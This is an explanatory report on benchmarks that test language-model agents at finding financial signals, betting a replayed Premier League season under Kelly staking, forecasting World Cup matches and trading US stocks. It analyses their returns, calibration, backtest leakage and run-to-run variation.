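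The agent's signals did better than the traditional method's with both models. But Huang and Fan do not describe the traditional method in enough detail to show that it had the same inputs and number of trials, and they give no uncertainty interval for the differences. The gap shrinks from 28 to 15 percentage points with LightGBM, so part of the agent's advantage may be that its signals are easier to combine.

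Liu and colleagues used a program to generate 99 standard accounting ratios, growth rates and combinations, and scored them with the same code as the agent's formulas. Of the program's formulas, 34% were significant, compared with 59% of the agent's. The best Sharpe ratio was 0.40 for the program and 0.54 for the agent. But the agent had advantages, since it could combine two themes while the program stayed within one, it received feedback, and its first prompt included the program's best signals.

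The results by round help to separate these advantages. In the first round, before any feedback, 44% of the agent's 34 formulas were significant, compared with 34% of the program's 99. That difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The agent's success rate then rose to 78% in the sixth round, probably in part because it learned from the results. But genetic programming also improves by reworking formulas that scored well, without any understanding of accounting. The highest t-statistic stopped rising after the fourth round, which suggests the later rounds mainly produced more formulas of similar strength.

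A language model could still be useful if it finds equally good signals in fewer trials, because fewer trials leave less room for luck. But counting only the model's own trials overstates this advantage if the model draws on trials that other people ran on the same data. To measure how well the model itself searches, a tester would have to compare it with other methods on data from after the model's training cutoff, or on artificial data with planted signals that no published research describes.

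## Agents that build betting models for a football season

An agent that bets on a football season must build a model from match data, work out whether the model predicts better than the bookmakers' odds, and decide how much to stake. In the searches for return signals, fixed code did this work. Prediction errors are easier to measure in football than in share prices, because every match has one of three results and the odds imply a market probability for each.

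In April 2026, the London start-up General Reasoning published KellyBench, a test in which agents build betting models and bet through a replay of the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, England's top football division. All five models in the main results lost money on average. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost roughly as much as a cautious bettor with no skill would lose to the bookmaker's margin. The other three lost more than half of their money because they estimated probabilities poorly, sized their bets badly and made plans that they never carried out.

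### One matchday

The agent starts with match records from 1993 onward, player statistics, lineups and bookmakers' odds, and works on a computer without internet access. One tool runs any code the agent writes and another reads files. Four more tools show the day's matches and odds, place a bet, show the bankroll, and settle the bets and move to the next matchday. The agent can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether the two teams will score more than 2.5 goals in total. It can stake any positive amount up to its whole bankroll, and it must place at least one bet before moving on. After each matchday it receives the new results and player statistics, so it can retrain its betting model. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, and one run with a language model of GPT-5.4's class costs about $2,000.

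The season opened on August 11, 2023 with a single match, Burnley against Manchester City. Burnley had just won promotion from the division below, and City were the champions. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had used ten earlier seasons to train a model that combined the predictions of many decision trees. The table compares the model's probabilities with the odds.

| Outcome | Odds | Probability implied by the odds | Agent's probability |
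|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 8.0 | 12.5% | 40.1% |
| Draw | 5.5 | 18.2% | 26.9% |
| Manchester City win | 1.33 | 75.2% | 33.0% |

Odds of 8.0 mean a winning £1 bet returns £8, including the stake, so the implied probability is 1/8. The three implied probabilities add up to 105.9%, and the 5.9% above 100% is the bookmaker's margin. Across KellyBench the margin is about 5.3%, so a bettor who picks outcomes without skill loses about 5% of the money staked.

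The agent had £220, which General Reasoning rescales to £100,000 when it reports results. It bet £17 on Burnley, £6 on the draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals. City won 3–0, and all three bets lost.

The reward for each matchday is the logarithm of the bankroll after the bets divided by the bankroll before them:

$$r_t = \ln\frac{B_{t+1}}{B_t}$$

Over the season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one. Halving the bankroll therefore lowers the total reward by as much as doubling it raises it, and losing the whole bankroll makes the total negative infinity. To maximise the total, an agent needs both good probabilities and the right stakes.

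### The Kelly stake

John Kelly worked out the stake that maximises this kind of growth in 1956. Suppose an agent bets a fraction $f$ of its bankroll, at odds $o$, on an outcome with probability $p$. A win multiplies the bankroll by $1+(o-1)f$, and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. The expected log growth is

$$g(f) = p\ln\big(1+(o-1)f\big) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

Growth is highest where the derivative is zero:

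$$\frac{p(o-1)}{1+(o-1)f} = \frac{1-p}{1-f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f^* = \frac{po-1}{o-1}$$

The numerator, $po-1$, is the expected profit on each pound staked. If it is zero or negative, the agent should not bet. The denominator is the profit on each pound if the bet wins, so for the same expected profit, the stake is smaller on long shots. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023), which applies betting theory to biology, notes that this strategy overtakes every other in the long run, but this holds only if the bettor's probabilities are right.

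For the bet on Burnley, the formula gives (0.401 × 8 − 1)/7, or 31.5% of the bankroll. The agent staked a quarter of that, 7.9%, which is the £17 in the example. Bettors call this fractional Kelly staking.

At even odds ($o = 2$), the formula reduces to $2p-1$, so an agent that believes it has a 55% chance of winning stakes 10%. The next table shows its typical result over 115 bets, the average number GPT-5.4 placed in a season. "Typical" means the agent wins exactly the share of bets that the true probability implies. The last column uses odds of 1.90, which include a 5.3% margin and cut the Kelly stake to 5%.

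| True chance of winning | Fair odds | With a 5.3% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, as the agent believes | +78% | +14% |
| 50% | −44% | −34% |

The average result is higher than the typical one because a few lucky runs end with very large gains. At fair odds and a true win probability of 55%, the average gain is about 214%. At a true win probability of 50%, the average gain is zero, even though the typical agent loses almost half its money.

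A season is also too short for an agent to tell from its wins and losses which row of the table applies to it. Over 115 even-odds bets, the standard error of its win rate is 4.7 percentage points, almost as large as the difference between 50% and 55%.

Overconfidence can turn a real edge into a loss. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives an approximation for even-odds bets in which growth per bet at the full Kelly stake is $2(\delta^2-\xi^2)$, where $\delta$ is the true probability minus one half and $\xi$ is the bettor's error in estimating that probability. If the true probability is 52% and the agent believes it is 55%, $\delta$ is 0.02 and $\xi$ is 0.03, so growth is −0.001 per bet. The agent typically loses about 11% over 115 bets, although each bet has a positive expected profit. With half the Kelly stake, the same agent would typically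 gain about 9%, which is the main reason to use fractional Kelly.

### Growth as a difference in accuracy

At fair odds, the growth of a Kelly bettor depends only on whether its probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. Let $p_i$ be the true probability of outcome $i$, $q_i$ the agent's and $m_i$ the market's. Fair odds are $1/m_i$. The agent can split its whole bankroll across the outcomes in proportion to $q_i$, which has the same effect as making the best Kelly bets and keeping the rest in cash. If outcome $i$ happens, the bankroll is multiplied by $q_i/m_i$, so expected growth is

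$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i} = \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}}_{D(p\,\|\,m)} - \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

$D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth and is zero when they match. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) derives the same result and adds that nothing else about the two sets of probabilities matters to a Kelly bettor. In the even-odds example, if the truth is 55%, the market's distance is 0.005 and the agent's is zero. If the truth is 50%, the distances swap and growth is −0.005 per bet.

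The same identity links money to log loss. When outcome $i$ happens, $\ln(q_i/m_i)$ is the market's log loss on that match minus the agent's, so at fair odds a Kelly bettor's log wealth rises by exactly as much as its log loss is below the market's. If the odds include a margin, the agent must beat the market by enough to cover it.

### Returns over five runs per model

General Reasoning ran each model five times. GLM-5 is from Z.ai and Kimi K2.5 is from Moonshot AI, both Chinese companies. The last column is the agent's log loss minus the market's on the bets the agent placed, so a positive number means the market was more accurate.

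| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Average bets | Log-loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | +0.080 |

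Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The average returns understate how badly the bottom three models did at their stated task, because a bankruptcy counts as a 100% loss in the average but as an infinite loss in the log-wealth reward.

A log-loss gap of 0.016 per bet adds up to 3.2 over 202 bets. As a rough guide, an agent that staked the full Kelly amount on each bet would lose about 96% of its money, even at fair odds. Opus lost far less, partly because it usually staked 15% to 25% of the Kelly amount.

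The gap probably exaggerates how inaccurate the models were across all matches, because it covers only the bets they chose. An agent bets where its probability is furthest above the market's, and those are often the matches where it has made its largest errors. In an extreme example, the model from one Gemini run used only five columns of bookmakers' odds, so it could do little more than reproduce those odds with noise added, and the agent bet on the differences the noise created.

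*JockeyBench* (2026), a test on horse races, shows how much money agents can lose on the bets they select. Agents estimated each horse's chance of winning without seeing the odds. Of 29 configurations, 25 had a positive log gain, but all 29 lost money on average over five runs after the racetrack took its share of the bets. With Kelly stakes capped at 1%, average losses ranged from 3.2% to 67.5%, and 13 of 145 runs ended in profit. In a closer comparison of nine models, most underestimated win rates overall, but all nine overestimated them on the bets they selected.

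The bookmaker's margin alone could explain the average losses of the two best models in KellyBench. A bettor without skill who places 115 bets of 2% of the bankroll loses about 11% on average, while GPT-5.4 lost an average of 7.9%. Gemini and Kimi lost two thirds or more of their money, which the margin could plausibly explain only if they also staked far too much.

The ranking of GPT-5.4 and Opus is uncertain. A test of their returns on each matchday found no significant difference (p = 0.21). In the first version of KellyBench, with three runs per model, Opus averaged −11% and GPT-5.4 averaged −13.6%, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's report *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니···“모두 손실”*. With five runs per model, their order reversed, and Gemini's average fell from −43.3% to −66.0%.

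General Reasoning also compared the agents with people and with an older statistical method, on the same season.

| Bettor | Return | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Person with two years' experience of football models | +5.1% | 39 |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | 140 |
| Dixon–Coles model | −15.4% | 249 |

Each person had a week to build a model. The Dixon-Coles method, published in 1997, estimates each team's attacking and defensive strength from past scores, and it did better than three of the five language models. The experienced modeller made the only profit in this table, but this is weak evidence of an edge because that person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over the 39 bets.

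### Backtests that included the answers

Most of the models ran simple backtests before the season, often found a profitable strategy and then lost money with it. One cause is label leakage, in which the results a model is supposed to predict enter its training data or inputs. General Reasoning found it in 7 of the 25 runs.

The most profitable Opus run had the most obvious data leak. Its backtest showed a return of 9,858% because the agent had calibrated the model's probabilities on the full training set, including results it then used to test the model. A return that high should have prompted the agent to look for an error before it placed a bet. The run still gained 21.5% in the real test, where it staked a quarter of the Kelly amount and at most 8% of its bankroll on each bet. That profit does not validate the backtest the agent relied on, and the small stakes limited the losses a bad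 model could cause.

Other backtests failed even without leakage. One GLM-5 run found a strategy that returned 2.62% on past data and used it without testing it on held-out matches. A return that small could easily be the luckiest result of several attempts. The experienced human modeller spent much of the week on this problem, designing about 260 features, carefully choosing test periods and corrections for multiple testing, and keeping fewer than ten of them. Several of the rejected features had worked for a few seasons and then stopped.

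Promoted teams were a further weakness of models trained on past Premier League matches. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so the data included none of their Premier League matches. A model may treat a promoted team as average, or rely on a record that no longer applies. One Kimi run used Sheffield United's win rate over all the years in the data to calculate an edge of 233% on the club, which went on to finish last. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for promoted teams. One GLM-5 run recognised that its edge on Luton came from missing data and stopped betting on their matches, but it continued to bet on the other two promoted teams. One GPT-5.4 run based its predictions on the bookmakers' odds for teams that its model had no data on, which avoided the error but gave it no edge on those teams.

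### Plans that the agents did not carry out

Many agents described a sensible strategy and then did something else. General Reasoning counted these failures among the 25 runs, and one run can have several of them:

| Failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Miscalibrated probabilities for draws or long shots | 22 |
| No general method for promoted teams | 22 |
| Incorrect use of the betting tools | 13 |
| No Kelly or other principled stakes when betting | 9 |
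| Declared the task complete during the season | 8 |
| Kelly code written but never used | 7 |
| Label leakage | 7 |
| Never retrained the model | 7 |
| Bankruptcy | 6 |

Almost every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so at length but then staked fixed percentages of its bankroll. One Kimi run wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes but never managed to call it because it kept formatting its tool calls wrongly. It sent the same broken command about 50 times in a row, and then another malformed call placed 98% of the run's bankroll on Burnley against Luton.

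GLM-5 had similar trouble acting on its own diagnoses. In one run, it wrote three reviews of its results and correctly identified that it overestimated home advantage and gave every match a 25% chance of a draw, but it corrected neither problem. An Opus run found in its backtest that bets on draws with a high expected value had returned 15.4%, but it placed only ten bets on draws all season. More of these bets might have lost money, because the backtests were unreliable.

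Some of these failures have little to do with finding patterns. An agent that declares the season over in December, or cannot format a command after hundreds of tool calls, may still have a good model. One Kimi run won 62.3% of its bets, the highest share in the benchmark, and at one point its bankroll was up 70%. It then abandoned its model in mid-December and ended with £25 of its original £220. The log-loss gap and the failure counts help distinguish such a run from one with a bad model.

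The instructions may have caused one of the failures. To prevent agents from betting on remembered results, General Reasoning told them they would lose their bankroll if they didn't follow a rules-based strategy. In several runs, Opus noticed that its model's edge on a promoted team was implausible, but it placed the bet anyway because its strategy was to follow the model. A person free to use judgement would probably have skipped the bet. But the instructions still allowed agents to add a rule for promoted teams, as GLM-5 did for Luton.

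### Adapting during the season

An agent can adapt by retraining the same model on new results, or by changing the model or the stakes when they are not working. General Reasoning rated how much each run adapted. Fully adaptive runs returned −11.1% on average, partly adaptive runs −49.6% and static runs −70.0%.

The stronger models also adapted more, so these averages do not show that adapting caused the better results. Comparing runs of the same model avoids that problem. The only Gemini run that retrained its model gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But one run is little evidence, and unlike the others, it also limited its stakes. The most profitable Opus run did not adapt at all. One GPT-5.4 run switched between four betting rules according to their recent returns and lost 32.9%, the worst result for that model. With so few bets, differences in recent returns are often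 due to luck.

It is also unclear how many agents failed to retrain. General Reasoning writes in its discussion that the majority of runs had this failure, but counts seven in its failure table. The two figures may use different definitions. For example, the first may include agents that retrained only once or twice.

Two runs changed course for a good reason. The Opus run that lost £28 on the first matchday realised that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams win. It replaced the model with one that predicts goals and pulls its probabilities toward the bookmakers' odds. Its bankroll recovered from £135 to £219, almost exactly where it had started. A GPT-5.4 run compared its model's log loss, 0.974, with the market's, 0.971, and concluded that it had no edge. It then bet one penny at a time on 60% of the matchdays, which is consistent with the Kelly formula for an agent that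 must bet but expects no profit. Unlike most of the other runs, it judged its model correctly and acted on that judgement.

### The expert rubric and attempts to help the agents

General Reasoning also had to consider whether the data contained an edge. It worked with experts who had been at quantitative betting funds to write a rubric for grading the agents' methods, with 45 criteria worth 52 points. For example, an agent receives one point for full Kelly staking and two for fractional Kelly, and it can also earn points for tracking changes in team strength or correcting for false positives.

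| Bettor | Rubric score |
|---|---|
| Experienced human modeller | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% |

Nearly all the agents built their models from team results and ignored the detailed player data. Runs that scored higher on the rubric tended to lose less money. About 8% of the runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, against about 55% of those that scored 0 to 5. This is partly because the rubric awards points for careful staking, which prevents bankruptcy whether or not the model is good.

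In three more runs, Opus received the rubric. Its score rose to 55.0%, and its average return was −0.7%, compared with its usual −11.2%. That difference of 10.5 points could easily be luck, since returns in the five original Opus runs had a standard deviation of about 24 points, which makes the standard error of the difference about 18. The higher score does show that Opus could carry out many of the methods once it had a list of them, so its original score was low partly because it didn't choose them.

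Giving Opus research to read did not have the same effect. In three runs, General Reasoning supplied a long report and more than 30 papers on football models and betting. In another three, it replaced its own harness, which summarises the agent's earlier work when the record becomes too long, with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The average final bankroll fell in both cases, though again three runs are too few to show that either change did harm. When given the research, Opus read the report but not all of the papers. It used Dixon–Coles models more often, although newer methods track changes in team strength better, and its rubric score did not improve.

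### How far one replayed season can be trusted

A single season leaves so much room for luck that one match can decide whether a run ends in profit. The best GPT-5.4 run gained about £75 on its £220. Late in the season, after losing ten bets in a row, it staked £8.64 on the match between Arsenal and Aston Villa at odds of 10. The bet returned £86.40, a slightly larger profit than the run made over the whole season. Bets based on professional models have the same problem. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) tested a model over 280 matches and found a return of 1.0% with Kelly stakes. Removing the two most profitable matches turned that return into a loss. In the same study, one of the least accurate models earned the highest return.

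Running the agents more often would not solve this, because every run bets on the same matches. General Reasoning resampled the daily returns of the five Opus runs 50,000 times, and about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. But all the returns came from one real season, so the simulation cannot show how Opus would do in a season with different surprises. The tests comparing models have the same problem, and General Reasoning acknowledges that they may overstate significance.

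KellyBench is also a hard test because it uses closing odds, the last ones before kick-off, which can reflect a late injury or the announced lineups. The agents did not receive this information for the coming match, but they could see the odds and could have started from them, adjusting only where their own data gave a reason. Bookmakers' margins ranged from 2% to 7%, and a small edge would have been easier to turn into a profit at the lower end. A lower margin would not have changed the log-loss gaps if the agents had placed the same bets, provided the market's probabilities exclude the margin.

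Agents had to bet on every matchday, but this rule explains little of their losses because a one-penny bet is enough to meet it. The rule mainly affected agents that did not find this option.

General Reasoning read the agents' records and found no sign that any of them had used remembered results. The season ended before the training cutoffs of all five models, so memory should have made the test easier. Before the opening match, one GPT-5.4 run noted that it knew City had won 3–0, which suggested betting on City and on many goals. It then decided that it had to rely on a betting model and followed that model's recommendations.

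Subtler uses of memory would be harder to detect. The season had 3.28 goals per match, compared with the usual 2.67, and 82 draws instead of about 97. An agent that remembered this could lower its probabilities for draws without mentioning a result. As in the FINSABER retest, memory cannot explain the losses, but it makes the three profitable runs weaker evidence of skill. The work also has not been peer reviewed, as Jacobs pointed out in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer* when the first version appeared.

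### Evidence from newer models

There appear to be no published KellyBench scores for models released since April 2026, so the losses above may not reflect how current models would perform. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) provides some evidence on slightly newer models. In that study, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off, so they could not have remembered the results.

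The market had a slightly better Brier score than any agent, 0.469 against 0.471 for the best. (Ding and colleagues add the squared errors for all three outcomes, so these scores can go up to 2.) Grok had a slightly better log loss than the market, 0.803 against 0.807. Differences this small over 104 matches are compatible with equal accuracy. The agents could search the web for odds, and their probabilities of a win for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, so they mostly reproduced its forecasts.

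Their betting results differed much more, from a loss of 18.1% of the money staked for Claude to a profit of 10.3% for Grok. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite, and it lost 24% of the money staked on those bets. Grok almost always backed the favourite. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament, and betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made a profit of about 10%, so Grok's profit does not indicate an edge.

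The World Cup agents gave their probabilities directly, whereas the KellyBench agents had to write programs to calculate them. *JockeyBench* compared the two approaches on horse races. Programs did better than direct estimates for eight of nine models with fixed stakes, and for seven of nine with capped Kelly stakes. However, only 8 of the 54 Kelly runs in that comparison ended in profit.

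## Agents that trade large US stocks in a replayed market

In rta-bench-1, Wang's stock-trading benchmark, the harness gives the agent ready-made indicators and the agent only decides what to buy and sell, whereas the football agents had to build a model before they could bet. It therefore tests whether language models can select stocks with familiar predictors more than whether they can discover patterns in raw data. In 91 runs of six models, no run had a significant alpha, and the agents' trades did about as well as random trades in the same sectors.

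The benchmark replays three periods of the US market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the bear market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026 up to November 11. In each run, one model trades through one period, with names and dates either visible or masked.

### One weekly decision

The agent starts with $100,000 and makes a decision after every fifth trading day. The first part of its prompt labels the market as risk-on, neutral, uncertain or risk-off and gives the readings behind the label, such as the trend of SPY and an index of expected volatility. The second part lists the agent's cash and positions. The third gives, for each of the 56 stocks, the price indicators and news score described earlier, the trading volume relative to normal, and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours. The prompt does not prescribe a trading style.

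The agent replies once with a list of orders and has no tools for further calculations. It can hold at most ten stocks and cannot borrow or sell short. An empty list leaves the portfolio unchanged. Orders fill at the next day's opening price, at a cost of

$$0.05\% + \frac{|\text{overnight price change}|}{10} + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\text{order size}}{\text{average daily volume}}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the stock's daily volatility. Suppose the agent buys $10,000 of a stock that trades $1 billion a day, has a daily volatility of 2% and opens 1% above its last close. The three parts are 5, 10 and 0.6 basis points, so the purchase costs about $16. The last part, which represents the price movement that the order itself causes, is tiny for an account of this size.

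### How the timing of news creates a false edge

Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. If a company reports good results at 16:05, this method pairs the headline with the 16:00 closing price. The backtest then buys at the pre-news price and profits from the jump the news caused.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule on the 2026 data. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline about better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and sells it short after one about worse-than-expected results or a lowered outlook. The table gives the average profit per trade in basis points.

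| | Matched by calendar date, traded from close to close | Replayed by publication time, traded from the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 | −6.7 |
| Headlines published after the close | +103.0 | −8.3 |

All of the apparent profit came from the 178 headlines published after the close. If each of them led to one of the 444 trades in the first column, the other 266 trades lost an average of about 15 basis points, even with the faulty method.

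The same error makes many kinds of news look useful. Wang sorted headlines into 22 combinations of event type and direction. Five of them had a significant relationship with the next day's return when the headlines were matched by calendar date, but none did when they were replayed by publication time. For example, switching to publication time reduced the return from betting against a stock after bad earnings news from 0.79% to 0.08%.

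Seeing the news early creates the false profit only if the backtest also fills orders at the price from before the news. In one trial, agents saw the evening's headlines before deciding, but their orders still filled at the next open. They earned 1.4 percentage points less than agents with correctly timed news, a difference that chance could explain (95% interval −4.4 to +1.9).

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, found a similar pattern in backtests that use only prices and volumes. For US stocks, letting a model trade at the same closing price its signal used changed the Sharpe ratio by between −0.08 and +0.41. Letting it trade at that day's opening price using data from the whole day raised the ratio by 4.3 to 22.8. The inflation depends on how far prices move between the assumed trade and the time the information becomes available.

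Even with correct timing, GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of the headlines' tone weakly predicted the next day's returns (correlation 0.021, t = 2.5). But 82% of the highest-rated stocks changed each day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per trade would have erased the profit.

### Testing the replay with a random future

Even with correct timestamps, the code could use data from the future, so Wang also runs the check described earlier, replaying the recorded runs on copies of the market that are random after a cut day. This needs no new model calls.

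Wang tested the check by planting 48 leaks of four kinds: headlines matched by calendar date, the next day's return added to the prompt, headline times read four hours early, and one headline in twenty dated three days early.

All 12 were leaks of a day or less in the 2026 runs. Suppose an agent decides on Tuesday and a leak puts Wednesday's return in its prompt. If the cut falls on Thursday, the copy still contains Wednesday's real return, so Tuesday's prompt does not change and the check misses the leak. A cut on Tuesday replaces Wednesday's return, which changes the prompt and exposes the leak. With the cuts moved to decision days, the unmodified harness passed in all 109 recorded runs that Wang tested.

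This is good evidence that the harness did not give the agents later prices or headlines. The check relies on the news feed's timestamps, so it would not catch errors in them. It also does not address the choice of 56 companies that are large today.

### Returns and alpha

The table shows average returns in the masked runs, with three references.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
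| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| All 56 stocks, equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

The trend-following rule, which trades when moving averages of the price cross, earned more than every agent in 2026 and 2020, but five of the six models beat it in 2022. Of the five simple rules Wang tested, it did best. The other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026, less than four of the six models did. The trend-following rule holds winners for months, so it benefits from a stock list made up of companies that stayed large. The comparison shows that profits like the agents' can be made without a language model,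 but it is weaker evidence that trend following is a good strategy.

The agents lost less than SPY in 2022 mainly because they held a lot of cash. On average, they had 44% of their money in stocks that year, 49% in 2020 and 57% in 2026. In the 2020 crash, they sold and bought back too late. They had 69% in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

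No run had a significant alpha in the four-factor regression described earlier, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value. In the median run, factor exposures accounted for 78% of the return. This share is calculated from the absolute sizes of the return's parts, so the remaining 22% can be a loss from stock selection. For example, if exposures contributed 7 points and alpha −2, the share would be 7/9, or 78%, although the portfolio earned only 5 points more than T-bills.

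A single run was too noisy to detect a realistic edge. The standard error of a run's alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of at least about 14% a year would have been statistically significant. An agent would have needed a true alpha of about 20% a year to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

The average alpha over all runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which almost excludes a positive average. But this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 18 combinations of model and period as independent, although the agents traded the same stocks in only three periods and chance affected many of their results in the same way. The number of significant alphas also suggests that the runs were not independent, since 91 independent runs should have produced four or five by chance alone.

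### Comparing each trade with a random stock

A run has only one return but can contain more than 200 trades, so Wang also scored each trade. If an agent bought a technology stock, for example, Wang replaced it with a random technology stock from the list on the same day and measured both stocks' returns over the next five trading days. Repeating this 1,000 times for all the trades in a run showed what random choices would have earned and where the agent's result ranked among them.

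The agents' average rank was the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected without skill. If the 91 runs were independent, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the result is compatible with no skill. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, when between four and five would be expected at each end by chance. When Wang kept each portfolio's weights but replaced its stocks with others from the same sectors, the average rank was 48.

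This comparison is fairer than one with SPY, because the random stocks come from the same list of successful companies. The stocks that agents sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days (t = 2.2), and Wang concludes that the agents sold too early. But over 20 days, both the stocks they bought and the stocks they sold beat SPY by about 1%, so the generally strong returns of stocks on the list may explain much of the apparent mistake.

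A follow-up study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), shows how large this effect can be. It measured returns after news for 88 combinations of news type, direction and holding period. Returns were significant in 14 combinations when measured against SPY, but in only four when measured against the average of the 56 stocks, about as many as chance would produce.

The five models that traded regularly all preferred stocks with high news scores, but the score had a correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days. No other indicator in the prompt had a significant correlation with returns either. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether an agent failed to recognise a useful signal or never received one. Planting a useful signal in the prompt would separate the two cases.

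### Trials without headlines

Wang tested whether the agents benefited from news by running GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash with and without headlines and news scores. Over 18 pairs of runs, returns without news were 0.3 percentage points lower on average (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). In another 18 pairs, Wang gave each stock a different company's news in one of the two runs, and returns in those runs were 2.2 points lower (−5.3 to +1.1). Neither difference is significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include a benefit of several points from real news.

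The agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their trades, yet bad news had little effect on what they sold. They sold 31.4% of the stocks they held that had recent bad news. When Wang hid the news, they still sold 31.2% of such stocks, probably because the prices had already fallen. Their response to news may depend on how prominent the headline is. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) had each model manage a single position instead, and both of these models sold everything after one fake headline.

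A faster agent might earn more from news, but the evidence is weak. For the ten stocks with the most earnings and guidance news in 2026, prices moved 0.40% in the direction of the news within about an hour (t = 2.03). Trading after that move and holding until the next day's close earned another 0.41% after costs, but this result is too uncertain (t = 1.1) to establish a profit or rule one out.

### Earnings announcements and bad news

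An ordinary week may contain few exploitable patterns, so Wang's follow-up tested agents when prices move more than usual. In the first test, the agents could trade before 598 scheduled earnings announcements. Some versions read only headlines, while others reasoned in several steps and also received prices, competitors' results and short-selling data.

The agents mostly bought, and none significantly beat a strategy of buying before every announcement. That strategy earned 18.1 basis points per announcement after costs (t = 0.86), gaining 71.2 in 2020 and losing 32.6 in 2026. A logistic regression using only the numerical inputs, without the text, had a higher alpha than the multi-step agent in all ten comparisons, but the differences were not significant for the models that covered every announcement.

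The best agent result probably came from memory. When Gemini 3.5 Flash could see names, it earned 32.6 basis points per announcement on announcements before its training cutoff and lost 25.5 on later ones. It earned 1.4 on the same earlier announcements when names were masked.

The second test covered 409 cases in which a stock fell at least 3% on bad news. Buying the stock in every case beat the average of the 56 stocks by 0.94% over 20 trading days, mostly because of 2020. The agents had to decide which falls were too large. With names visible, Gemini judged 368 of the 385 falls it assessed to be too large, and it bought 96% of the stocks. No agent's selection did significantly better than buying in every case.

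### Variation between runs of the same model

Runs of the same model with different seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, and runs repeated with the same seed still differed by 5.4 points. Models sample their answers at random, and small changes to the code between some of the runs may have added to the difference. GPT-5.6 Luna's six masked runs in 2026 returned between 1.5% and 16.1%.

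This variation is enough to explain the ranking of models in that period, when the best and worst averages were 8.7 points apart. If returns vary normally, a gap of 5.2 points between pairs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points per run. Six equally good models with one run each would then be about 12 points apart from best to worst. Some of the averages include several runs, which lowers the expected gap to roughly the size that Wang found. A tester would need about 37 runs of each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between them, and the result would apply only to that period.

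Results vary more between runs in some other harnesses and less in others. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports Sharpe ratios from −1 to +2 for the same model on identical market data. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), the monthly returns of two simple agents had standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.66 percentage points across three runs. If monthly differences are independent, the largest of these would grow to only about 2 percentage points over ten months.

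Small differences in timing can also affect results. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) compared identical cryptocurrency agents whose schedules differed by 15 minutes. In one case, one agent lost $88 and the other gained $21.

### Following a cash rule

The agents were better at carrying out a given rule than at choosing stocks. In a trial with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the market label was "uncertain" or "risk-off". Its share in stocks was 30.3 percentage points lower on average than in runs without the rule, and lower in all six pairs. The largest fall from a peak was 9.4 points smaller. The estimated effect on returns was −5.6 points, but the interval ran from −19.4 to +4.5, so it is unclear whether the rule raised or lowered them.

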